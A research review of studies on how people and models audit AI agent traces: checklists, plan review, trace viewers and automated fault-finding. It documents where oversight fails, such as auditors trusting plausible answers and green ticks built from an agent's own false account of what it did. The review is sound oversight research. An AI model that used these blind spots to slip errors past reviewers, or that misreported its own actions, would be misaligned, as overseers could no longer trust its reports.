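The pizza error most closely resembles split attention. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. To catch this, a person has to compare a line of text in one panel with a picture in another. Such errors may be common, since the most frequent agent error in the formative study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) was a mismatch between the action the agent described and what the screenshot showed.

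The other errors were mostly omissions. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible. In six of the aquarium runs, it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because she happened to be watching. Moving the recorded events closer together would not have helped people see a page that the agent never read.

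Many participants started with the final result, and some looked into the details only if the result seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." People in *When Should Users Check?* similarly compared the last screenshot with what they expected, and scanned the history only if the two didn't match. Some then overlooked the original mistake because the agent had carried on working and they expected it to correct itself later. If a wrong answer looks plausible, an auditor may never open the log, in which case the log's layout makes no difference.

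People probably check even less at work than in a study. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

Participants in the first study found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries and prepared examples of each by hand:

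- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design was a short text that explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The checklist listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Below it was a list of assumptions, such as that the user did not want guest passes with a museum membership.

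Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each design, and could open the full trace at any time.

| Measure | Flowchart | Citations | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
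| Times participants turned to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The accuracy figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst designs were only six judgements apart. A more serious flaw is that each design came with its own three questions, and the flowchart's questions may have been harder.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others accepted an answer because they saw evidence for it, but didn't notice that the evidence was incomplete.

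In the constructed run about invoices, for example, a flowchart might have boxes for correcting the invoices, listing the people affected and sending the notices. The order is sensible, but the error lies in who was on the list, which the box doesn't show. An auditor who accepts this flowchart does so because nothing in it gave her a reason to look for the two distant facts, not because she tried to combine them and failed. The flowchart's weakness therefore comes mainly from abstraction, which can hide relevant detail along with the irrelevant.

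### Why the separated checklist may have worked

The checklist had the opposite problem because it separated facts from the sequence of events. One participant complained that the context was "very torn apart", and people turned to the full trace more often with the checklist than with the other designs. Yet they recognised the most wrong answers with the checklist, although a simple split-attention account predicts that such a display should do badly.

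The theory can be made to fit this result, but only after the fact. The checklist separated each fact from the events before and after it, but it put each requirement next to the evidence that the agent had met it. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct may need the second connection more than the first, which would make the checklist closer to an integrated view than the flowchart was. But if the flowchart had worked better, the theory could have explained that just as easily, on the grounds that the flowchart kept related steps together.

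The designs also differed in content. The checklist told people what to check, and De Koning, Rop and Paas found that students did better when told to combine a text and a picture. The checklist also showed what the agent couldn't find. One participant ranked it first for that reason, since the other two designs gave an impression of confidence that the run didn't justify. Either feature could have helped people even if the facts had stayed just as far apart.

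Time is another possible explanation. People spent almost two minutes longer on wrong answers with the checklist than with the flowchart. In the code review experiment by Baum and colleagues, the time a reviewer spent was the strongest factor in how many defects they found. The visits to the full trace may even have helped, because people who read the original record after a display confuses them may find errors they would have missed with a display that was easier to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest that losing the context might encourage people to think harder, but they did not test this.

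On average, participants preferred the checklist and the citations to the full trace. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the full trace came first and the flowchart last.

### Linking the checklist to the trace

For the third study, the researchers tried to keep the checklist while restoring the context. They put the requirements and assumptions below the trace and linked each one to the relevant passages and screenshots. Clicking on a requirement scrolled to and highlighted its evidence. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement.

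Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, so the comparison is much fairer than the one between the three summaries.

Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the linked checklist, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24, and that the whole difference came from two right answers they rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

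People did seem to find errors sooner with the linked checklist. When they correctly rejected an answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 with the ordinary trace. With so few people, however, the confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

The linked checklist also changed how sure people felt. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after each judgement:

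| Judgement | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one. That doubt is useful because it might lead an auditor to look again or ask a colleague. With the linked checklist, people were about equally confident whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong. Each average for missed errors is based on only 11 judgements, and the confidence interval for the increase ranges from almost no effect to a very large one.

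Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be partly to blame. They prepared the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. In the constructed run, "no emails to customers" could get a tick if the agent reported that it had notified the account managers. The auditor would then see the rule next to false evidence that the agent had followed it.

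People also tended to check easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant accepted an answer because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them. Another said he was trusting the agent's search for information to be complete and "can't really check that".

These results bear on two of the earlier predictions. Prediction one was that an integrated view would help auditors find more errors on global questions, or find them sooner. There is some sign that people found errors sooner, but no sign that they found more. Prediction seven was that links would recover much of the benefit of an integrated view. People used the links and praised them but caught no more errors, which suggests that they had not been missing errors because they had to search for the evidence.

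Several things complicate the comparison, however. The ordinary trace already linked actions to screenshots. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have evened out their scores. The new interface also had more parts to read. One person struggled to track changes across them, and another disliked that selecting one item hid the highlights for the rest.

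*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern with 14 people and a different display, which gathers the web pages behind an agent's answer in one place. People who reached the correct answer took 130 seconds with the display and 168 without it, and average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with it, compared with 4.82 without it. Accuracy was 82% with the display and 75% without it, but the difference was not significant. Without the display, people kept switching between the agent's answer, its log and their own browser. Gathering the evidence in one place appears to save some of this work, but neither experiment shows that it helps people notice more errors.

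Confidence can mislead even without any special display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at detecting defects varied considerably between tasks. They tested the code and looked at its output, but left out the one check that could have revealed a hidden fault. An auditor who has been this busy may assume she has been thorough.

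### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

Someone who reviews a plan in advance has no result to compare it with, so she must rely almost entirely on whether the process looks reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people used an agent that could handle simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. For each of six tasks, the agent presented a plan with up to three levels of numbered steps. Three of the plans were good and three were faulty. About half the participants could edit the plans. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

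The researchers gave a person one point for trusting a good plan or distrusting a faulty one, and none otherwise. The average was about 0.50, whether or not people could edit. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored about the same, because half the plans were good. Most people came close to doing that. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the good plans, but only from 0.03 to 0.27 on the faulty ones.

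In one task, the agent had to make two currency transactions, and the plan put both into a single main step. The agent could carry out only one action per main step, so it would skip a transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit the plan had a button that split a step in two. The agent completed the task correctly 10% to 13% of the time when people could edit the plan, and never when they could not. The error is global because the step looks fine until the reader combines it with a rule from somewhere else. Spotting it also requires knowledge of the agent system.

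Editing improved this plan a little, but it lowered the quality of all three good plans and one of the faulty ones on a five-point scale. People who edited also reported more mental demand and frustration. One participant called the planning "really challenging" and admitted to leaving most of the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The experiment had no flat version of the plans, so it can't show whether the nesting contributed to any of this. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. Newer models write better plans, but that might make the remaining faults harder to spot, because a reviewer who has approved twenty good plans has little reason to suspect the next one.

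Even when the plan had the top rating, the agent got the task wrong about a third of the time. For a trip to Japan, it often followed a good plan and then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants had to approve each action, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, because some of them caught the bad choice, which nobody could have caught by reading the plan.

Prompting people to question an AI's plan might make them read it more critically. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts it wrote from them. Three plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, a second had to imagine what would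 happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button.

The people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but their rate differed significantly only from that of the group that imagined a failure, not from that of the group with no prompt. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. In that analysis, all four groups rank in the opposite order from the raw scores, and the faulty tasks look easier rather than harder. The simplest explanation would be that the second analysis coded wrong judgements as right ones, in which case the two analyses agree, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

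Because the draft was already there, the participants were not really reviewing a plan in advance. In separate interviews with 12 people, five went to the draft first and only four started with the plan. The prompts at least got people to look at steps they had skipped and go back to the source material.

Plan review may still be worthwhile when reviewers overlook many faults. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on the live web using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible. Reviewing a plan can prevent an error that nobody would have found later. In the constructed run, if the user noticed that the plan left out her rule about customers, she could add the rule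 to the brief for sub-agent B, and no auditor would have to connect event 1 with event 33.

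## Viewers built for reading agent traces

If nobody catches an error in the plan, an auditor has to find it later in the record, which for many developers is a long text file. The five developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed struggled to tell from such files how the agents had acted and where they had gone wrong. Some messages, such as the output of a script an agent had written, were hard to understand even on their own. Several research groups have since built viewers that reorganize the record, and a few have tested them against flat logs.

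### The case against the flat log

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked eight people who build multi-agent systems how they had diagnosed recent failures. All eight found it mentally demanding to get an overall picture from the logs. Three took notes and rearranged the information, and two of those three reconstructed the agents' plan by hand. The developers sometimes wanted to look at two similar actions together when one was at the start of the log and the other in the middle. A flat log can therefore split attention too, as the second prediction assumes.

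Kim and colleagues make the argument more general. A log can contain everything that happened without showing which events matter for a particular conclusion. A reviewer often starts from something the agent claims and asks what supports it, which file holds the evidence, what produced that file and whether anything checked it. A chronological log doesn't show this directly, so she has to rebuild the structure of the task. Rebuilding it more carefully improves the audit but takes more time as the log gets longer.

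The theory of extraneous load supports a stronger objection to the flat log than the complaint that it is untidy. In the constructed run about invoices, an auditor who follows sub-agent B through the flat log has to skip every second event, because those events belong to sub-agent A. The lead agent had kept the two jobs separate, so the auditor has to separate them again only because the display mixed them.

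Real logs are also much longer than 40 events. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) measured 3,973 records of agents trying to fix software bugs and found that they averaged 35,664 lines each. An auditor can't read everything at that length, so she needs a way to decide where to look.

This evidence doesn't show that each sub-agent should have its own closed branch. The developers complained about raw text, and a flat log with clear formatting and a filter for each agent might have satisfied some of them. Kim and colleagues also want reviewers to see a structure other than a tree of sub-agents.

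### How LEDGER combines layers and links

Their system, LEDGER, runs alongside an agent and builds a graph of its work. They tried it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It works in four steps:

1. A program copies the messages, tool calls, results and file references without interpreting them. These are the trace records.
2. A language model groups closely related records into "evidence nodes". A command and its output form one node, for example. Files, tables, plots and code changes have nodes of their own.
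3. The model groups the evidence nodes into "workflow nodes", which represent phases of the task such as planning, inspecting data, checking a result or making a claim.
4. The model links nodes that are related and labels each link. Besides the four labels mentioned earlier, "frames" joins a requirement to the work it governs, and "informs" joins a result to a later decision that it shaped.

In one example, an agent had to clean hourly air-quality readings and describe how pollution varied over the day. Its first script failed because a software package was missing. The agent changed the script, ran it again and wrote a report. A reviewer can start with the report's main claim, follow links to the plot and tables behind it, and continue to the script, the failed run and the repair. One table shows how much data was missing, so the reviewer can check whether the readings were complete enough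 to support the claim.

LEDGER shows that a viewer can be both hierarchical and integrated. A reviewer sees the phases first and opens them for detail. Links gather events from different phases around one claim, so she can move from one of these events to another in a single step.

In the constructed run, the graph would still lack a "frames" link from the user's rule to C's email if the model missed that the rule applied. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions mark unsupported claims and unchecked files, which would at least make some missing links visible.

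Errors in such graphs can also mislead readers. In *Graph of Trace*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a second agent draw a graph of a scientific agent's work as it happened. Experts judged 120 of 125 links correct. However, when the scientific agent started a new line of work late in a long run, the second agent sometimes attached it to the end of the previous one, so independent work looked as if it depended on what came before. In other cases, the graph left some experiments unconnected to the final report.

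### Tests in which people looked up facts

The largest improvements were in studies where people answered specific questions about a run. Zhao and colleagues built AgentGUI, which shows agents at desks in a pixel-art office and has separate tabs for an agent's activity, files and terminal. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run using AgentGUI, and as many about another run using the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's own viewer. The questions included how long the agent had spent on each activity and which files it had produced.

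*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the viewer VibeTrace with the ordinary log of OpenCode, a coding agent. VibeTrace gives each subtask or sub-agent a card with a small flowchart of its actions, with failed actions in red. The test measured how well people understood what the agent had done and whether they could find errors.

Jyu and colleagues asked five people to search sets of 25 records for one with a certain property, such as a command the agent had repeated at least 20 times. Their viewer merges repeated actions into one node and colours each node according to whether the agent was looking for the bug, changing the code or testing the change.

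| Study | People | Compared with | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Another graphical viewer | 93%, up from 80% | 90 seconds, down from 145 |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Ordinary agent log | 95%, up from 76% | 44 seconds, down from 100 |
| Jyu and colleagues | 5 | Command-line text viewer | 84%, up from 8% | Not reported |

The AgentGUI study compared two graphical viewers with the same kinds of information, so it can't show whether either is better than a flat log. The questions also came with guidance on where to look, which removed some of the searching. The difference in accuracy depends partly on one person who scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

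The gain from 8% to 84% is the most striking, but the tasks favoured the graphical viewer. One was to find a record with an output of more than 20,000 characters, which a short program could do better than a person. Everyone also used the text viewer first, so they had practised the tasks before they used the graphical one. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

VibeTrace provides the best support for the third prediction, that a clearly labelled nested view is at least as good as a flat log for local questions. But it differs from the log in many ways besides nesting, including its colours, its flowcharts and the details that appear when a user points at an action. Any of these could have produced the improvement. Red marks are especially helpful for finding a failed command, but every action in the constructed run succeeded, so an auditor would see no red marks.

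### Tests in which people looked for unknown errors

Three other studies are closer to auditing because participants had to find out for themselves what had gone wrong. All three used a flat log for comparison.

Epperson and colleagues tested their debugging tool, AGDebugger, with six people. The tool has a list of messages and an overview in which each message is a small rectangle, coloured by its type, sender or recipient. Clicking a rectangle scrolls the list to that message. Each person examined one failed run with the full tool and another with a version that had no overview and no way to edit messages and rerun the agents. They had 15 minutes for each run and knew both the right answer and the agents' wrong one.

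Participants described the errors equally well with both versions. With the full tool, they read for about 10 minutes on average before trying any changes, so the overview didn't spare them much reading. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages. With only six people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the overview.

The closest comparison between a layered view and a flat one is Sheng and colleagues' study of DiLLS, a viewer with three layers. The top layer summarizes the agents' plans and how they carried them out, the middle layer shows individual actions and their outcomes, and the bottom layer holds the detailed logs. Twelve developers diagnosed a faulty multi-agent system with DiLLS and with a simplified version that had only the detailed logs. They identified significantly more potential errors and reported less mental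 demand when using DiLLS.

This is evidence that hierarchy can help in an open-ended search, where split attention should do the most harm. But the comparison didn't test layout alone, because a language model wrote the summaries in the upper layers and the simplified version had nothing equivalent. The developers may have benefited from the summaries rather than from the way DiLLS nested them. The number of potential errors can also rise if people report things that aren't wrong.

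In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) compared two groups of six students and doctoral candidates. One group used AgentStepper, which shows the agent's exchanges with the language model in one column and its exchanges with its tools in another. Each message has a one-sentence summary, and a separate panel lists every change to the code. The other group had the raw logs, which they could open in any program. Everyone first answered 14 questions about one run and then had 12 minutes to find the bug behind each of two failed runs.

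The groups did almost equally well on the questions, with 67% for AgentStepper and 64% for the logs. Many of these questions needed several events together, such as how the agent's last four changes were related. The groups differed much more in finding bugs. People with AgentStepper found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, and people with logs did so in 2 of 12. (Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew the agents.)

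They call this difference statistically significant for both bugs, but the samples are too small to support that. For each bug, three of five people succeeded with AgentStepper and one of six with the logs. If the tool made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in five.

In one of the bugs, an agent tried to change some code and received a message that the change had succeeded, although the code stayed the same. AgentStepper let people compare the message with the list of actual changes. The mismatch resembles the pizza order in which the log and the shopping cart disagreed. But the changes were very hard to work out from the logs alone, so AgentStepper provided new evidence as well as arranging it better.

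In all three studies, people knew that the run had failed. An auditor often has to decide whether anything is wrong, and none of the studies tested that.

### Studies that collected only opinions

Atlas (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a viewer for long research runs that shows each run as a tree with the research goal at the root. The branches show which ideas the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and links connect each step to the papers, experiments and reports that came from it. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat panel and file viewer.

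On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding what the agent had decided and why was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat panel. Median workload, on a scale of 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat panel. The chat panel contained the same postponed and rejected ideas, but participants often overlooked them because they had to pick them out of a long sequence. This is unusually direct support for the claim that arrangement matters even when the information is available. Suh and colleagues did not measure whether people's judgements were correct, so the study does not show that Atlas improves auditing.

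Six of the researchers then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had worked, but then found from the tree that the agent had failed to get the intended data. Auditors need to catch this kind of error, but this is only one case.

The other two studies of this kind are weaker. Gao and colleagues had five experts rate seven runs from 1 to 5. Average usability was 4.29 with the graph and 2.51 with only the raw dialogue, logs and code. But each of the seven ratings for the raw material is exactly 40%, 60% or 80% of the rating for the graph, and one is 0.8, which is below the bottom of the scale. The experts may not have rated the raw material separately. The researchers may instead have asked how much less usable it was than the graph and calculated its ratings from the answers.

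In *TraceView*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five researchers use a viewer that shows an agent's thoughts, actions and results as a graph. The researchers' median rating for whether the viewer was more efficient than raw logs was 5 out of 5, but they did not also do the task with raw logs. At least one gave the lowest possible rating for whether the graph could be understood without guessing.

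Favourable opinions of a viewer are poor evidence that it helps people catch more errors. In the study of the linked checklist, people became more confident without becoming noticeably more accurate.

### Less searching or less combining

Answering a global question involves finding the relevant events, keeping them in mind and working out how they are related. Most features in these viewers help with finding. For example, *Agent ATO* (2026) describes a viewer in which pointing at an action on a timeline, such as a test command, highlights every other action with the same label. No study has tested the features separately, so the table sorts the main ones by what they are likely to relieve, judging from how they work.

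| Feature | Example | Finding events | Keeping them in mind | Working out the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search or filter | VibeTrace can show only slow or costly steps | Helps if the auditor knows what to look for | Little help | No help |
| Drill-down | Atlas opens a card with the details of one step | Helps if the labels are accurate | Little help | No help |
| Highlighting | Agent ATO marks actions with the same label | Helps with similar events | Some help | Helps with repetition |
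| Labelled links | LEDGER joins a claim to its evidence | Helps if the link exists | Some help | Helps if the label is right |
| Side-by-side panels | AgentStepper shows messages and code changes together | Some help | Helps | Little help |

A filter for outgoing messages would help the auditor of the constructed run find C's email quickly. She would still have to remember the rule, find the contact list and realize that the people on it were customers. Side-by-side panels would leave her less to remember because she could see the list next to the email, but she would first have to choose those two events.

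Labelled links are the only feature in the table that supplies some of the reasoning, and they are only as reliable as whoever creates them. Language models create them in LEDGER and Graph of Trace. In TraceView, people create them and choose labels such as "misinterpretation" when an agent draws the wrong conclusion from a test result. Manual labelling may be more trustworthy, but it is slow. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which the first round of labelling 14,000 pairs of events took months. TraceView also allows links only within a step or between neighbouring steps, so it cannot link the user's rule to an email much later in the run.

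In the container port experiment, most of the extra time on global questions came after people had found both activities, so tools for finding events, such as search and links, would solve only part of the problem. Similarly, participants in the Atlas study reported that Atlas made it easier to see how outputs were related, but some found the two displays equally useful for judging whether findings contradicted each other or answered the research question.

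Atlas has a simple feature that may be worth copying. It keeps the research goal at the root of the tree, and each step's card explains how the step was meant to serve that goal. A log viewer could go further and always keep the user's whole request on the screen. In the constructed run, the rule about customers would then be next to every event, including the email, and no model would have to recognize in advance that the rule and the email belonged together. The auditor would still need to think of comparing them, but she would not have to remember the rule or scroll back to it. Nobody appears to have tested this with auditors.

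### How far a viewer differs from a printed page

The classroom experiments relied on the fixed layout of a textbook page. A student could bring the solution into the diagram only by drawing the connections herself, as Roodenrys and colleagues taught students to do. An auditor with a good viewer can search for a word, hide an agent or open two records together. The distance between two events in the original log matters much less if she can move between them with one click.

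This weakens the analogy a good deal for specific questions. An auditor who wants to know whether any agent emailed a customer can search for emails and open the contact list next to them, which gives her a small integrated view. A nested view and a flat log may then work about equally well, because she will hardly use either in its original form.

The analogy is stronger when the auditor doesn't know what she is looking for, because she needs a term to search for or a category to filter by. The people who used raw logs in Hutter and Pradel's study all opened them in VS Code, which has a search function, and still found the bug in only 2 of 12 attempts. Being able to change the layout does little to help an auditor who has no reason to connect the user's rule with the contact list.

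Auditors may also not use the controls they have. During the week-long trial of Atlas, most people stayed in the chat panel and did not discover the other views of the agent's outputs on their own. When following links, one participant had to remember where they had been before. In the controlled study, three of the 14 participants preferred the ordinary display for keeping track of their place, though two of them thought they were still learning to use Atlas. A viewer can reduce the work of reading a log, but the auditor then has to decide what to open, hide and compare.

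These decisions will probably get harder as more agents work on one task. Suh and colleagues designed Atlas mainly for single agents and doubt that its tree would stay readable with many agents in parallel. They also note that a decision may emerge from interactions among several agents rather than from a single step. In the constructed run, no agent decided to break the user's rule, so a tree with one node for each agent's decisions would not show where the run broke the rule.

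## When the reading is divided or handed to a model

The split-attention effect concerns one person who combines separate sources. When many agents work at once, the record may be too long for one person to read, whatever viewer they use. An organization can then divide the reading among several people, or have a language model read the record first and report what it finds. Either way, someone still has to connect the facts that make up a global error.

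### Fifteen students and ten problems

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that divides the reading. A language model breaks a long piece of reasoning into segments and arranges them in five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations. It records relations between segments, such as "depends on" and "contradicts". The system sends simple segments to programs or language models and difficult ones to people. Several auditors vote on each segment, and the system combines their votes into a verdict on the entire piece of reasoning.

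In the human part of the test, 15 doctoral students in computer science checked the reasoning of two small language models on 10 school mathematics problems. TRUST, which combined the students with programs and language models, had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a central audit by people alone and 0.30 to 0.50 for single language models that read the whole reasoning.

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of an auditor's reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of the real errors that she reports. If she reports 10 errors, of which 8 are real, and there are 16 real errors, her precision is 0.8 and her recall is 0.5. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, which here is 0.62. An auditor can't score well by reporting everything, because her precision would be low, or by reporting only the one error she is sure of, because her recall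 would be low.

Besides dividing the reading, TRUST added programs, which are very reliable at arithmetic, and pooled the votes of several auditors, so the gain from 0.77 to 0.89 doesn't show that dividing the reading helps. A fair test would give people the same help with the undivided text. Versions of TRUST that cut the text at random or at fixed lengths scored only 0.40, which suggests that it matters where the cuts fall. However, those versions ran on one small language model, so they may also have used different checkers from the full system. With ten problems, a few judgements could change any of these scores noticeably.

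TRUST's advantage was smaller in a test without people. On 200 annotated pieces of reasoning, it was right 72.4% of the time, against 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. In another test, it was right 34.1% of the time, while one of the models working alone was right 60.9%, although that model was strongly biased towards its own reasoning.

### Errors that no auditor's part contains

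TRUST shows each auditor only the segments assigned to her, because a company may not want outsiders to reconstruct its model's full reasoning. But this also prevents her from connecting her segments with anyone else's.

Suppose four people audit the constructed run about invoices, each reading one agent's log. The lead agent's auditor might notice that the brief omits the user's rule, but she can't tell whether the omission had any effect. The other three would see nothing wrong, so all four could reasonably approve their logs.

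More votes would not solve this. TRUST gives each segment a weight w and a value B, which is 1 if enough auditors judge the segment correctly and 0 if they don't. The audit succeeds if the sum of w × B over all segments reaches a set share of the combined weight. In the constructed run, every auditor could be right about her own segment. Every B would then be 1, and the audit would succeed with the highest possible total even though the run broke the user's rule. The calculation protects against auditors who misjudge segments, but it has no term for an error that lies between segments.

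Huang and colleagues also worry about auditors who approve everything without reading it. Such auditors would usually be right, because an estimated 70% to 85% of segments are correct. They propose planting known errors, such as a wrong sign or a confusion of units, to see who misses them. Each of these errors fits inside one segment, so an organization would have to plant errors that span several to find out whether anyone checks the connections between segments.

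Errors of this kind can be common. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five service agents could each compensate a customer up to a limit. The company also capped the customer's total compensation, and the agents together exceeded that cap in 47 of 60 runs. An auditor with only one agent's log might find every payment permitted and miss the breach, which adding up all the payments would reveal.

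This suggests dividing the work by rule instead of by agent. One auditor would follow payments through every log, and another would follow emails. Each would read parts of several logs but have only one rule to remember. TRUST did not test this kind of division, which covers only rules that somebody has thought to assign. Comparing every pair of logs instead is impractical in a large run, because the number of pairs rises from six with four agents to 719,400 with 1,200.

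### How well models find the faulty step

A language model can often take in a whole record at once, so it may not need to divide the reading, but early results were poor. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, contains 148 agent traces in which people marked 841 errors (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, 2026). A model has to identify the type and location of each error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, never picked the exact step in TRAIL's traces and came within two steps in only 18% of them. Always guessing the middle step would have been exactly right in 10% of the information-retrieval traces and 3% of the programming ones.

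Who&When, another early benchmark, asks which agent caused a failure and at which step. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give its best results in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents. For the benchmark Traverse, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in long runs and then asked six leading models to find it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) and *BLADE* (2026) each present a method for guiding a model through a failed run. The best results were:

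| Source | What the model had to find | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, on Who&When | Agent responsible | 53.5% |
| | Decisive step | 14.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues, on Traverse | First mistake in software engineering | 26.8% |
| | First mistake in computer use | 32.3% |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Critical step | 34.1% |
| *BLADE* | Agent responsible | 66.8% |
| | Faulty step | 57.6% |

The rows come from different collections of runs, so they don't measure progress over time. They show that models are better at identifying which agent made a mistake than which step it happened in, and that even the best methods miss many faulty steps. On Traverse, models did worse as runs got longer. People working separately agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so vague definitions explain only part of the difficulty. A much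 smaller model trained on these human judgements did better than all six leading models, which suggests that the ability to find mistakes depends partly on training.

Dividing the reading doesn't automatically help a model either. In the *BLADE* experiments, a model given the whole trace at once found the right step 52.0% of the time. This was the best result among the seven alternatives to the new method, some of which were more elaborate.

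Models do far better when they are told what to check. Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, a system that checks an agent's run against a list of requirements. One model looks up small parts of the record and proposes factual claims. A program or a separate model call then compares each claim with its source, and only claims that pass can support a verdict. On 2,586 requirements from 100 runs of a personal assistant, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96. On runs with planted faults, it detected 97% of the faults, and it raised false alarms on 2% of the matching runs without faults.

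Some of these requirements are global. In one run, the agent reported a customer's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Sauron found the mismatch because one requirement was that the two figures match. It could probably also find the error in the constructed run if someone listed "no customer receives an email" as a requirement.

### Findings that a person can look up

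The auditing model in EAIR has the more open task of finding any failure that arises between agents. For each one, it has to identify the handoff or other interaction where the failure arose, trace the path from there to the harm, and cite the steps that prove it.

In one example, a finance manager says in a meeting that he is inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. A summary leaves out the lack of approval, the customer database then lists the request as reviewed, and the final email presents the discount as approved. The model's finding puts these steps together, which gives its reader a small integrated view.

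Ma and colleagues tried the model on 100 traces from an outside collection, covering seven agent frameworks, without showing it the existing annotations. It reported 29 findings and cited 95 pieces of evidence, each of which matched a real step and an exact quotation. A person can therefore look up all the evidence, but a genuine quotation may not support the conclusion drawn from it. The figures also don't cover errors the model missed.

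A separate test used 100 of EAIR's own simulated runs, 44 of which contained the failure under study. The model identified all 44. It also flagged 33 of the other 56 runs, and someone has to read those to tell false alarms from real problems of another kind. A different model with the same instructions identified only 18 of the 44.

The required format made the findings much easier to check. With it, the citations led to actual steps for 80 of 81 findings, compared with only 42 of 87 when the same model wrote its findings as free text. To check the other 45 free-text findings, a reader would have had to search the record.

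### One more account to compare

A model's summary is shorter for the auditor to read, but it adds another source to compare with the others. If she reads in the summary of the constructed run that C notified the right people, she still has to work out which events this refers to and check them against the sentence herself. Unless the evidence is next to the sentence, the summary and the record are another pair of separated sources.

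Citations make it easier to check what a summary includes, but they don't help an auditor find what it leaves out, because an omitted event has no link to follow. If the summary never mentions the user's rule, the auditor can confirm every sentence and still miss the error. To find omissions, she has to read at least some of the record without using the summary as a guide, which takes up part of the time the summary saved.

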